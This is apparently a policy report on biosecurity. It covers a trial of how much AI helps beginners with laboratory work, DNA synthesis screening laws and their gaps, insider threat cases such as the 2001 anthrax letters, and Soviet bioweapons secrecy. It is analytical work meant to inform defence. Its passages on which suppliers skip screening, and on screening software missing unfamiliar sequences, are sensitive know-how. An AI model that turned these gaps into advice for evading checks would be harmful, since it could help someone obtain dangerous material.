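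The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Nine successes are too few to show much about whether AI helped. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6 per cent, the rate with AI could be anywhere from about 2 to 17 per cent. The top of that range would be a gain of just over ten percentage points, about the same as the gain behind Righetti's higher risk estimate, though he was considering a virus as complex as influenza.

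Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish. They planned the trial assuming that about 19 per cent would succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed predicted 12 and 27 per cent. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial is also weak evidence that AI helps a great deal. After low completion rates weakened the planned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes the possibility that AI made people less likely to succeed, and it makes a threefold improvement improbable. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, which also suggests a modest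 benefit, even though that group did not finish more often.

AI helped most clearly with growing cells, where 69 per cent of beginners succeeded with it and 55 per cent without it. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 80 against 63 per cent. Far fewer people managed to assemble DNA, and the AI models often gave wrong answers about that task. In Sandberg and Nelson's model, help with an easier step such as growing cells adds little to the danger. A future AI model that made fewer mistakes on the hard tasks could matter much more than one would expect from the average of 1.4.

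AI makes a much larger difference when the work is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the people using them, which suggests that beginners do not know how to get the best answers from a model. In the laboratory trial, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show how to do the steps by hand.

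The models in the trial are now old. Participants did most of their work before GPT-5 became available to them, about two weeks before the end of the trial. In April 2026 SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biological filters off. They scored higher than every human expert on SecureBio's fixed tests of biological knowledge. Their results were strong but less conclusive on tests that required the model to carry out a task. High scores cannot replace another trial with people, because the models of 2025 already outperformed experts on some biology tests and most of the beginners who used them still failed.

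AI developers also publish their own judgements. xAI, which makes the Grok models, writes that hostile and helpful requests are becoming harder to tell apart as models improve. It plans broader testing before release and better monitoring afterwards. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the company has trained the model to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Both companies sell the products they are assessing, so they have an interest in finding their safeguards adequate.

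### What AI could change for a watcher

Hong and colleagues measured whether beginners succeeded but did not study whether anyone would have noticed them, so we can only infer how AI affects detection.

Most worryingly, a plotter may no longer need human help. An expert may wonder why a stranger wants advice, and a plotter could avoid that suspicion by asking a chatbot instead. The trial cannot confirm this, because its rules barred both groups from asking anyone for help. A better test would let volunteers consult anyone they liked and count how many people each group approached. The five successes without AI show that websites and videos can already replace some human teaching, at least for people who have a laboratory.

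The volunteers had a laboratory with equipment and materials. Hong and colleagues deliberately left out acquiring supplies and setting up a workplace, the stages when suppliers, landlords and neighbours would have the best chance of noticing something. Help from a chatbot would not hide deliveries from the people who make them. If these stages take up most of the time in a plot, faster laboratory work will shorten the lead time only a little.

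The direct evidence on speed is limited. In the trial, people with AI successfully grew cells about six days sooner than people without it, but there was no significant time saving on the other tasks. Taking six days off a year-long plot would hardly change the chance that somebody notices it. A larger effect could come from the people Righetti identified who would otherwise give up after three to six months.

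AI could also keep some plotters going for longer by helping them see progress. That would make them more dangerous, but it would also give others more time to notice them. The trial shows no sign that AI kept people from giving up. Thirteen people with AI and twelve without it dropped out or missed too many sessions. But they were paid volunteers, and their reasons for staying may have little in common with a plotter's.

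Despite these losses, monitors gain a new source of evidence, the record of the conversation with the chatbot. People in the AI group sent an average of 23 messages a day over about 37 sessions, or some 850 messages each, and 60 per cent of them also uploaded images. A plotter who used a chatbot in the same way would leave its provider a detailed account of his work in his own words. Most lone attackers keep their preparations to themselves, so such a record could reveal some plots that friends and relatives never hear about. But a plotter would probably write less than the volunteers, who had nothing to hide.

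The record may also be hard to interpret. The volunteers were all innocent people learning ordinary laboratory skills, but a plotter could ask many of the same questions, which is the difficulty xAI describes. A reviewer would need some further sign, such as a stated wish to hurt people or an interest in a particular pathogen. Even then, if the company only refuses to answer, the person is free to carry on, as happened before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

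Some developers release "open-weight" models, which people can download and run on their own computers, leaving no provider with a record of their use. The High-tech Panopticon would still record the screen, so a defender of population monitoring could argue that good private models make such monitoring more necessary. The alternative is to monitor something the plotter still has to get from other people.

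### How a company checks a DNA order

Laboratories have long ordered DNA online by sending a company the sequence they want, which the company then makes and mails to them. In 2006 a buyer obtained a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not properly vetted the purchase. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* lists this among the episodes that exposed the weakness of existing safeguards. Many companies now follow a common screening protocol from the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group.

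The check covers both the order and the customer. *CRC-Screen* (2026) explains that software compares the order with lists of "sequences of concern" from pathogens and toxins and passes any match to a human reviewer. Most customers face little more than an identity check. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* says that the company should confirm every customer's identity. If the order contains a sequence of concern, the company also needs to establish that the customer is legitimate and has a proper use for the product.

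Gammack, who heads a company that sells DNA, says in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that when an order produces a match, companies in his industry investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make it. These checks cost money, delay some orders and occasionally mean turning away business. A competitor that skips them may win the sale, so he wants the law to require them of every seller. His company would benefit from such a law, but the problem he describes is real, because a dangerous buyer needs to find only one careless seller.

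### Who must check

Governments have moved towards compulsory screening, but the rules still leave large gaps.

| Place | Rules | Whom they address | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of 5 November 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Loss of funding and other penalties, with full effect from October 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Guidance of 8 October 2024 | All users and providers | Guidance |
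| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act | Nobody until it becomes law | Still under debate in October 2026 |

The American policy replaced a 2024 framework and is much stricter for those it covers. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA and the machines that make it from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders above a short minimum length and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software, so the government will no longer have to rely on suppliers' assurances. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

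The policy also covers "benchtop" synthesisers, which let a laboratory make DNA without placing an order. New machines will have to refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This requirement builds chokepoint monitoring into the equipment. It does not cover machines that laboratories already own, and a proposed trade-in scheme is voluntary, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on coverage in the journal Science.

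The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. This is a serious omission for a measure against lone actors, who are unlikely to hold a federal grant. Suppliers that serve both markets may choose to screen everyone, but the policy does not require it. An estimated 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. However, *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* points out that other laws restrict the supply of certain toxin and export-controlled sequences to any buyer, so providers must at least check for those.

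Congress could close the gap. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write binding rules, and the House of Representatives has its own bill. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). In mid-November, NTI was still urging Congress to combine the two bills and pass the result early in its next term.

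Britain's guidance applies more widely than the American policy because it does not depend on who funds the work. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, the British guidance tells providers to verify every customer's identity and to ask for updated details every 18 months. Customers should declare when an order contains a sequence of concern, and for some organisms they must prove that the law allows them to have it. The guidance carries no penalty, so it still depends on companies' willingness to follow it.

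The European Commission proposed its Biotech Act at the end of 2025. The proposal includes gene synthesis screening, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). An Austrian parliamentary committee was still debating the proposal on 7 October 2026 (OTS, *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats*, 2026).

Elsewhere, some countries have no explicit screening framework, according to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*. An international technical standard has existed since 2024, but no country has to adopt it. DNA is easy to post across borders, so a country's own strict rules protect it only partly.

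### How much screening catches

Nobody has an exact count of the synthetic DNA orders that go unscreened, but ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) reports an expert estimate of 20 per cent. The share of companies that do not screen could be higher, since a few large suppliers can account for most orders.

*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a strategy published by the Institute for Progress, argues that roughly 80 per cent of commercial providers must screen before the risk falls meaningfully. It adds that incomplete coverage can still work well if buyers do not know which companies check. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) describe this as the strategy of their own organisation, Sentinel Bio, which also helped to fund the trial by Hong and colleagues. Their goals for 2030 are for more than 80 per cent of companies to screen and for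 90 per cent of providers to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests.

If 80 per cent of companies screened and 90 per cent of those did it competently, a dangerous buyer who chose a company at random would meet a competent check 72 per cent of the time. That would be much better than having no checks, but it would fall short of the six in seven plotters (about 86 per cent) whom monitoring would have to stop to cancel the extra risk in Righetti's AI scenario.

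Published research has found that screening software is less reliable at catching dangerous sequences that do not closely resemble those on its lists, and AI design tools could make that problem worse. Monrad and colleagues, who have campaigned for screening, accept that technical advances in the past six months mean that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself. They expect better software and wider rules to help, but say they would give screening a lower priority if it proved less robust than they had hoped.

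Reactions to the American policy are similarly mixed. 王 quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University, who calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will have enough money for the work. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks the policy will make misuse harder but finds some of its key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University regards screening as one tool among many and would put more resources into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against any pandemic, including one that checks on purchases could not have detected.

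### Screening DNA compared with watching people

The main advantage of checking purchases is that the seller can delay a sale until it knows more about the buyer. In the earlier example, the petrol station sold the arsonist shopkeeper fuel without knowing why he wanted it. A DNA company can hold an order until it is satisfied with the buyer's reason, so lead time is much less of a problem than it is for an officer watching a camera.

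An order for synthetic DNA or RNA is also a more dependable signature than leakage, because a plotter can hide his intentions from his family but has to tell the supplier which sequence he wants. IFP says that almost every route to engineering a pandemic-capable pathogen relies on synthetic DNA or RNA. Screening is therefore well suited to the lone-actor attacks that Righetti models. It would not have helped against the Cologne ricin plot or the Oregon poisonings, because neither needed synthetic DNA, and it would not stop someone from stealing a pathogen from a laboratory.

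The warning signs are also easier to distinguish from ordinary behavior, because orders for sequences of concern are much rarer than anger or extreme views. False alarms do less harm, too. Bostrom's hundred-to-one ratio concerned innocent people sent to jail, whereas a scientist whose order is flagged may only have to send more documents and wait. A company can therefore tolerate far more false alarms than a police force could. But a researcher with a genuine job and a harmful purpose may look exactly like a legitimate customer.

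Interception is easier in one way, because refusing an order needs no police officer, but harder in another, because a refusal stops only that purchase and the buyer may try again, so reporting matters as much as refusal. Under the American policy, screening services will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they cannot resolve. Monrad and colleagues also want to develop ways for other parts of the biological supply chain, such as contract laboratories, to report signs of misuse to the police. The police would then have a named buyer and a specific order, which is more information than most tips about an angry relative contain.

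Good screening would also reduce how much population monitoring could add. Suppose 100 plotters try to buy DNA, screening stops 72 of them, and monitoring alone would have caught 50. If the two work independently, monitoring catches only 14 of the 28 that screening missed. Together they stop 86, 72 of them without watching the public. Monitoring could add even less if the plotters who get past a supplier are also the most careful about what they do and say elsewhere. Screening would not affect plots that need no synthetic DNA, so monitoring would still have to catch those.

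## Case files of insiders with authorised access

Checks on DNA orders can stop an outsider from making a pathogen, but someone who already works with one may not need to order anything. Specialist skills, a stock of bacteria and late nights in a laboratory would look alarming in an outsider but are part of an insider's job. A watcher therefore has to know how that person or workplace normally operates and notice departures from it.

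Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, report that insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known.

### The anthrax letters of 2001

In September and October 2001, somebody mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. The spores infected at least 22 people, five of whom died. After seven years, investigators concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax for two decades at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID) in Maryland. He killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment.

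If the investigators identified the right man, the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) contains enough detail to work out who could have noticed what, and when.

| Signature | Who held the information | Time before the first letters |
|---|---|---|
| Obsessive behaviour towards a fellow researcher | The researcher | More than 20 years |
| E-mails about paranoia and delusional thoughts | Two close colleagues, and the Army's computers | About 15 months |
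| Plots of revenge involving poison, according to a therapist | His psychiatrist | Roughly a year |
| Sharp rise in night and weekend laboratory work | USAMRIID's door records | About a month |
| Three long nights alone in the laboratory | USAMRIID's door records | Three days |

The door records are the clearest example of someone departing from his own pattern. From January to July 2001, Ivins spent just under nine hours in his laboratory suite outside normal working hours, or about an hour and a quarter a month. His out-of-hours time rose to 11 hours in August and 31 in September, then fell to 16 in October and three by December. He was alone there for more than two hours on each of the three nights before the first letters could have been posted, and he went in on eight consecutive nights before the second mailing.

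USAMRIID had kept these records since 1998, so somebody could have spotted the change by comparing one month with the next, without any new surveillance. Even a check at the end of September could have mattered, because four of the five victims died after the second mailing.

It is less certain that a manager would have recognised a threat. Ivins later said he went to the laboratory to escape a difficult home life, and on some of those nights he recorded checks on mice for a colleague's study. A manager might have accepted either explanation. Investigators also knew the dates of the letters when they studied his hours, which made the pattern easier to see. But asking about odd hours would have taken little work, because only fourteen people had access to the suite that autumn. If each person's hours looked equally odd in one month out of a hundred, the manager would have had to ask about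 fewer than two cases a year.

Ivins's e-mails gave more warning but were harder to interpret. In the summer of 2000 he told a former colleague that his paranoia frightened him and that he could not stop his delusional thoughts. The messages that the Department of Justice quoted contain no plan to send anthrax, and most people with paranoid or delusional thoughts never hurt anyone. Other people knew about his distress but not about any plot, as in the studies of leakage by lone attackers.

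His clinicians apparently knew more. In March 2001 he wrote that a therapist had wanted him jailed. Another therapist told a court in July 2008 that his psychiatrist had considered him homicidal, and that his plots involving poison dated back to at least 2000.

### What the investigation found afterwards

The search for the sender included something close to a trial of population monitoring. Investigators gathered 10.4 million records of visits to web pages with contact details for the targets and similar organisations, and looked for anyone who had viewed all the relevant sites before the postmark dates. Two of the 234,827 internet addresses matched, and both belonged to programs that index the web for search engines. Ivins may not have needed to look anything up, since agents later found a letter he had sent to NBC News in 1987 at the same address used on the 2001 envelope.

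Skill and access led investigators to an innocent man, Steven Hatfill, a former USAMRIID researcher who had once had access to the strain of anthrax used in the attacks. In 2001 he had also filled several prescriptions for an antibiotic that treats anthrax, though he had an infection that explained them. Several people reported him, and by August 2002 the public knew that the FBI was interested in him. Investigators eventually cleared him because he had never had access to the rooms that held the batch they identified as the source.

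In December 2001 investigators asked members of the American Society for Microbiology for help, and the researcher Ivins had been obsessed with replied. In early 2002 she told them that he seemed unstable and worked with anthrax. Ivins was helping the investigation as an expert at the time. Her tip looks decisive now, but investigators went on to make preliminary inquiries about 1,040 people.

Tracing the material narrowed the search far more than screening people had. Scientists compared the spores from the letters with 1,070 samples from every laboratory known to hold the strain. Eight samples shared four genetic mutations with those spores, and investigators traced all eight to one flask in Ivins's care. Up to 377 people had been able to enter the buildings' high-containment rooms since he filled the flask. The work took until 2007 and helped identify a suspect, but it came too late to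 prevent the attack.

By July 2008, agents were following Ivins and had put a tracking device on his car, searched his rubbish and read his e-mails. But he made his most explicit threat in group therapy on 9 July, when he said that he planned to kill co-workers and would get a gun within a day. A social worker called the police the next morning, and officers took him to hospital that afternoon. The warning sign was unmistakable, a clinician heard it, and about a day's notice was enough to intervene. The hospital released him two weeks later, over the social worker's objections, and he took a fatal overdose within days.

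### How strong is the case against Ivins?

In 2009 a judge authorised a panel of nine, mostly psychiatrists, to study Ivins's medical history (CBS News). The Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel concluded in March 2011 that the anthrax attacks "could have been anticipated" and prevented (KUNC, 2011). The panel thought his history should have disqualified him from his work (Reynolds, 2011, *Final Report on Independent Amerithrax Review*). Ivins had told clinicians about past break-ins, but the managers who hired him did not ask for the records (Arizona Daily Star). The panel found that staff could have discovered the disqualifying behaviour in his medical record if they had pursued it (Good Morning America).

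The panel wanted to learn lessons from Ivins's case, and it assessed his warning signs believing he was guilty. Its chairman, Gregory Saathoff, was a longtime FBI consultant who had proposed the panel himself, according to The Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree*. Saathoff acknowledged that people very close to Ivins believed he was innocent, and attributed this to Ivins's skill at hiding his obsessions. An article in The Hospitalist warned that experts who also advise the police risk unintended bias, and that readers might infer guilt from distasteful behaviour.

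The National Research Council examined only the biological, physical and chemical evidence. In February 2011 it found that the genetic results were consistent with Ivins's flask being the source but did not prove that it was. According to KUNC, the scientific evidence alone could not establish that he was the perpetrator. Prosecutors relied on his hours, e-mails and conduct to complete their argument. If Ivins was innocent, the table of signatures describes a troubled man who worked late, and shows how convincing a false alarm can be.

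### An unidentified saboteur at Doel 4

On 5 August 2014, somebody opened a valve at the Doel 4 nuclear reactor in Belgium and drained about 65,000 litres of lubricating oil from its steam turbine. The turbine overheated, and the reactor shut down automatically. The damage was in the non-nuclear part of the plant, so no radiation escaped, but the reactor stayed out of service until December. Investigators suspected someone with authorised access but have not publicly identified a culprit.

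The first known sign was the loss of oil, which the control room's instruments registered with too few minutes left to save the turbine. Any earlier signs are unknown because the culprit is unknown. A worker walking towards a valve would not have looked suspicious, and a list of everyone on site that day would contain many people with good reasons to be there.

Cameras throughout the building might have identified the saboteur, which counts in favour of the High-tech Panopticon, but the operator could get that benefit by filming only its own plant. After the sabotage, it installed more cameras and required people to enter some areas in pairs. A second person can intervene immediately, even if nobody has identified the dangerous worker beforehand.

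Insiders have sabotaged other nuclear plants besides Doel. Bunn and Sagan cite a study in which American regulators counted 32 possibly deliberate acts of damage at 24 reactors and construction sites between 1974 and 1980, and attributed most of them to insiders. Many saboteurs at nuclear plants seem to have wanted to send management a message rather than spread radiation, so their behaviour beforehand may be a poor guide to how someone who wants to kill many people would behave.

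### What the doctors knew before Germanwings 9525

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525, Andreas Lubitz, locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The airline knew that he had suffered from severe depression during his training, but not that he had become ill again. French accident investigators found that his symptoms had returned by December 2014 and that he had seen several doctors. Two weeks before the crash, one of them recommended hospital treatment for possible psychosis. No doctor alerted the airline or the aviation authority, and Lubitz hid a sick note that covered the day of the flight.

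His doctors thus had the decisive information for at least two weeks. More specific signs appeared later. German prosecutors found that someone had used his tablet in the days before the crash to search for information about suicide and cockpit door security. On the outbound flight, about two hours before the crash, he briefly rehearsed the descent while the captain was out of the cockpit. The flight recorder logged the rehearsal, but nobody was monitoring the data live. The final descent lasted about ten minutes, and an officer watching through a camera could not have opened the door.

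The pilot's searches about suicide and cockpit doors were alarming chiefly because of his job. People look up suicide for many reasons, and a nervous passenger might wonder about cockpit doors. A system that scanned everyone's web searches might have flagged him, but distinguishing him from those people would have required knowing his occupation. A government that can link searches to occupations could limit its monitoring to pilots.

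German law allowed doctors to break confidentiality to prevent serious harm, but the French investigators found that doctors lacked clear guidance on when to do so and feared the legal consequences. Requiring doctors to report dangerous patients could deter those patients from seeking treatment. Suppose eight out of ten dangerously ill pilots see a doctor when they can rely on confidentiality, but only four do if doctors must report them. The airline learns about four pilots instead of none, but the number who go untreated rises from two to six. Compulsory reporting helps only if grounding the four who are reported prevents more harm than treating the four who stay away would have.

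After the crash, many airlines required two people in the cockpit at all times, though some later dropped the rule. A two-person rule can still fail. Bunn and Sagan describe a 2004 bank robbery in Northern Ireland, where two managers had to open the vault together. The thieves took both managers' families hostage and stole £26 million.

### Why organisations discount warnings

Employers often have strong reasons not to suspect their own staff. Bunn and Sagan find that organisations which regard their employees as a carefully screened elite tend to assume that insider threats happen elsewhere, whereas casinos and diamond mines expect some employees to steal. In 1984, after India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, ordered an attack on Sikh separatists, officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer edge of her compound. She refused because she feared damaging her reputation as a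 secular leader, and two of the guards, one of them her personal favourite, killed her.

Bunn and Sagan also warn of the "halo effect", in which people assume that a likeable colleague is trustworthy. Ivins may have benefited from it. The Arizona Daily Star reports that he came across as a comical juggler who played the organ in church on Sundays.

Sometimes colleagues recognise a problem, but acting on it brings them only trouble. Before US Army psychiatrist Nidal Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009, he had spent years defending suicide bombers in front of colleagues and supervisors. An FBI-led task force also had his e-mails to a suspected foreign terrorist. But removing an officer was slow and difficult, and the Army was short of people with his specialty. Staff at each posting kept a detailed personal file and destroyed it when he moved on, while the evaluations that followed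 him were all positive. More monitoring would have added to information that several people already had but did not want to use.

Laboratories may be even less prepared to recognise misuse. In early 2022, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025, *Unmet Expectations*) surveyed 127 life scientists at an American university, asking different groups about different risks. About 70 per cent of those asked had received training on laboratory accidents, but only 13 per cent had received any on deliberate misuse. Junior researchers and staff most often answered that they never, or almost never, considered deliberate misuse in their own laboratory. Only 37 people were asked about misuse. Almost all the participants worked in lower-containment laboratories, so people who handle the most dangerous pathogens may be more alert.

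### Vetting people who work with pathogens

Background checks are meant to find reasons to refuse someone access. In the United States, anyone who handles certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must pass an FBI check against criminal, immigration and other records. In a personnel reliability programme, managers also review a worker's conduct, health and personal circumstances before granting access, continue to review them afterwards, and can suspend access if a concern arises. Since 2012, American laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents have had to keep assessing their staff in this way.

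The Army calls its version "biological surety". The Federation of American Scientists' *Army Issues New Regulations on "Biological Surety"* (2008) explains that revised rules, dated the day before Ivins died, denied access to staff who behaved aggressively or threateningly. Arrogance, inflexibility, suspiciousness and extreme moods could also disqualify them. Applied literally, that list could exclude many academics. Managers must decide how much arrogance is too much, and they may be lenient with employees they like.

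The same article cites a Washington Post report that Ivins kept his security clearance and laboratory access until 10 July 2008, the day the police took him to hospital and more than eight months after agents had searched his home. Stricter criteria would have made little difference if nobody had been willing to apply them.

Programmes also depend on what workers disclose. The Washington Times (2011) reported that Ivins left his mental illness off medical forms and that officials did not follow up on his troubling behaviour. The panel's 14 recommendations included having workers consent to the release of their medical records. This would let officials check for illnesses that workers leave off their forms, but it could also discourage people from seeking treatment, as compulsory reporting might for pilots.

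There is little evidence on how well such vetting works. In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, declined to recommend a national personnel reliability programme, partly because it saw little evidence that such programmes could predict who would become a threat. Counting the workers who lose access would not show whether vetting works, because most of them might never have harmed anyone. A low count could mean the staff are trustworthy, dangerous applicants stay away or managers overlook problems.

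Bunn and Sagan give reasons to expect that checks on insiders will sometimes fail. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie-detector tests. Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of weapons-usable uranium from a Russian plant in 1992, had been a trusted employee there for many years. No check at the time of hiring can detect a motive that develops later. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), the panel that studied Ivins did not claim to have found a profile of a bioterrorist, and none of its members believed one exists.

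Even an inaccurate check is more practical in a small group, though. If a programme flagged one worker in 20, it would flag about 19 of the 377 people who might have had access to the flask. A manager could speak to all 19 within a week or two. At the same rate, screening 250 million adults would leave 12.5 million people to investigate.

### Using a small group to buy time

Bostrom proposes screening laboratory applicants more strictly while a technology is still too difficult for most people to use. The proposal depends on there being few people to screen. He values the time it would gain because governments could introduce longer-lasting protection before the technology spreads.

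To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the people with access create a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, and screening halves it. Over five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 9.6 to 4.9 per cent. Once 50 million other people can use the technology, screening the original group hardly affects the total risk. The five years are therefore useful only if governments spend them developing something that will still work afterwards, such as a vaccine or a reliable way of controlling an essential ingredient.

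Screening applicants also misses people who already have the job. Ivins had worked at USAMRIID for about two decades when the anthrax letters were sent, so he would have had to be screened around 1980 or reviewed throughout his career. Bostrom therefore recommends monitoring staff in some biological laboratories as well as checking their backgrounds. Even so, if a single person could devastate civilisation, halving the number of dangerous insiders would leave an unacceptable risk.

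The length of the delay depends on how quickly amateurs catch up with trained biologists. In Righetti's AI scenario, people without laboratory doctorates already account for most of the lone-actor risk, so watching trained biologists would no longer add much delay.

### What a handful of cases can support

A few cases can show that vetted professionals sometimes attack the people they serve, but not how often. Suppose 10,000 people had access to dangerous pathogens for 20 years and one of them carried out an attack. The best estimate would be five attacks per million workers a year, but the 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.13 to 28. Righetti's figure of 0.3 attempts per million biologists fits within that range, as does a rate 90 times higher.

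These cases also became famous because they ended badly. There are no comparable files on the scientists who worked late for a month, the pilots who hid depression and flew safely, or the officers whose alarming opinions never led to violence, so nobody can calculate how many innocent workers a given warning sign would flag. A blind comparison with colleagues in similar jobs, like the one that would test checklists for lone attackers, could help estimate that number.

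The cases offer some support for looking first at information institutions already hold. Lubitz's doctors knew he was seriously ill, the Army had years of warnings about Hasan, and USAMRIID's door records showed Ivins's unusual hours. Monitoring the whole population would have duplicated much of this at far greater cost. But there are too few cases to say that insiders usually give such warnings, and whoever sabotaged Doel 4 may have given none.

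## Histories of secret state weapons programmes

If Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters, he had to hide his plans from the laboratory that employed him. In a state weapons programme, the employer orders the work, pays for the buildings and punishes anyone who talks. Such programmes are far bigger than anything one scientist could attempt, so outsiders have much more to notice, yet the Soviet Union and Iraq each ran a biological weapons programme for more than a decade before admitting it.

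### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but it began its largest effort just as other countries were agreeing to give them up. The United States renounced its biological weapons in November 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, producing or keeping such weapons, opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, dates the Soviet leadership's decision to expand its programme to the end of 1971. He adds that the American and Soviet negotiators dropped a British proposal for on-site verification, so inspectors had no right to check whether countries were complying.

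In 1973 the Soviet government founded Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that concealed much of its biological weapons work. Many of Biopreparat's plants also made medicines and veterinary products, some for export. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, puts the whole programme at 40 to 50 sites and about 65,000 staff. Roughly 30,000 worked for Biopreparat, 15,000 for the military directorate in charge and 10,000 on weapons against crops and livestock. These figures rely partly on the memoir of Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director. American officials thought he exaggerated how much the programme could produce, although Western visitors were later astonished by the capacity of some plants.

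Very few of the 65,000 people in the Soviet biological weapons programme knew what it was for. Smithson, who interviewed more than 100 former Soviet weapons scientists, describes four levels of access. Most recruits thought they had joined to study diseases. At the second level, their superiors told them that the research had a military use, but only for defence against an American programme. At the third level they learned that the weapons were for attack, and at the fourth they heard details of particular weapons. A typical employee befriended by a foreign agent might therefore have described the work as medical research and believed it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) says the programme was more secret than the nuclear one because it was about to become illegal under international law.

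### What outsiders believed

Western governments had clues about the Soviet biological weapons programme. During the Second World War, German officers questioned captured Soviet soldiers who had worked at military facilities, and in 1945 the Americans captured two of those officers. Zilinskas says that some of their information was wrong but much of it was worthwhile. The programme's main outdoor test site was on Vozrozhdeniye Island, in the Aral Sea. Overhead photographs from 1957 suggested that the island was a biological test site, but a 1965 American report did not classify it as one, partly because the markings on the ground were smaller and vaguer than those at known proving grounds.

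In 1969 the CIA judged that the Soviet military was sceptical about biological weapons. Smithson calls this assessment very inaccurate, but Zilinskas reports that the programme was stalling in the late 1960s and that commanders considered ending it. The CIA may have been roughly right about commanders' attitudes in 1969, and its estimate may have become badly outdated only when the leadership changed course two years later, a decision that no photograph could have shown.

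By the 1980s, American analysts had linked at least seven military sites to the Soviet biological weapons programme. They concluded from scientific literature that Soviet researchers were trying to engineer pathogens. An anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979 had added to their suspicions. In an assessment that has since been declassified, the CIA suggested, based on published Soviet research, that limited testing of prototypes might have begun as early as 1981. Much of this was correct, but Doug MacEachin, then the CIA's head of arms control, later said that such estimates "went beyond the evidence too many times". British and American officials tended to assume that a country with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones.

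Soviet officials wrongly believed that the United States still had a secret biological weapons programme. The United States let journalists watch it dispose of its biological weapons, but the KGB, the Soviet security service, told Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme was continuing. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories and complained that the visit was superficial. It is hard for any government to prove that it has no secret programme, and the United States had made this harder for itself. According to Leitenberg, an American deception operation used a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret programme still existed, and officials did not stop it until mid-1971. He concludes from interviews that the operation did not influence the Soviet decision about its own programme.

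### What two defectors changed

In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain. (Zilinskas dates the defection to March, but Leitenberg and the National Security Archive give October.) His description of the Soviet biological weapons programme disproved the assumption about nuclear powers, and by March 1990 Britain and the United States were asking the Soviet government to end the programme. They raised it as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, kept denying that the programme existed, though Politburo documents show he knew about it.

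Gorbachev let Western experts visit some sites after staff had removed evidence and memorised cover stories. The visitors still noticed test chambers and stricter containment than the stated research needed. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in January 1992 that the programme had existed. Alibek defected later that year. He had held a more senior post than Pasechnik and could describe the programme's production capacity, its weapons and the military's plans for using them.

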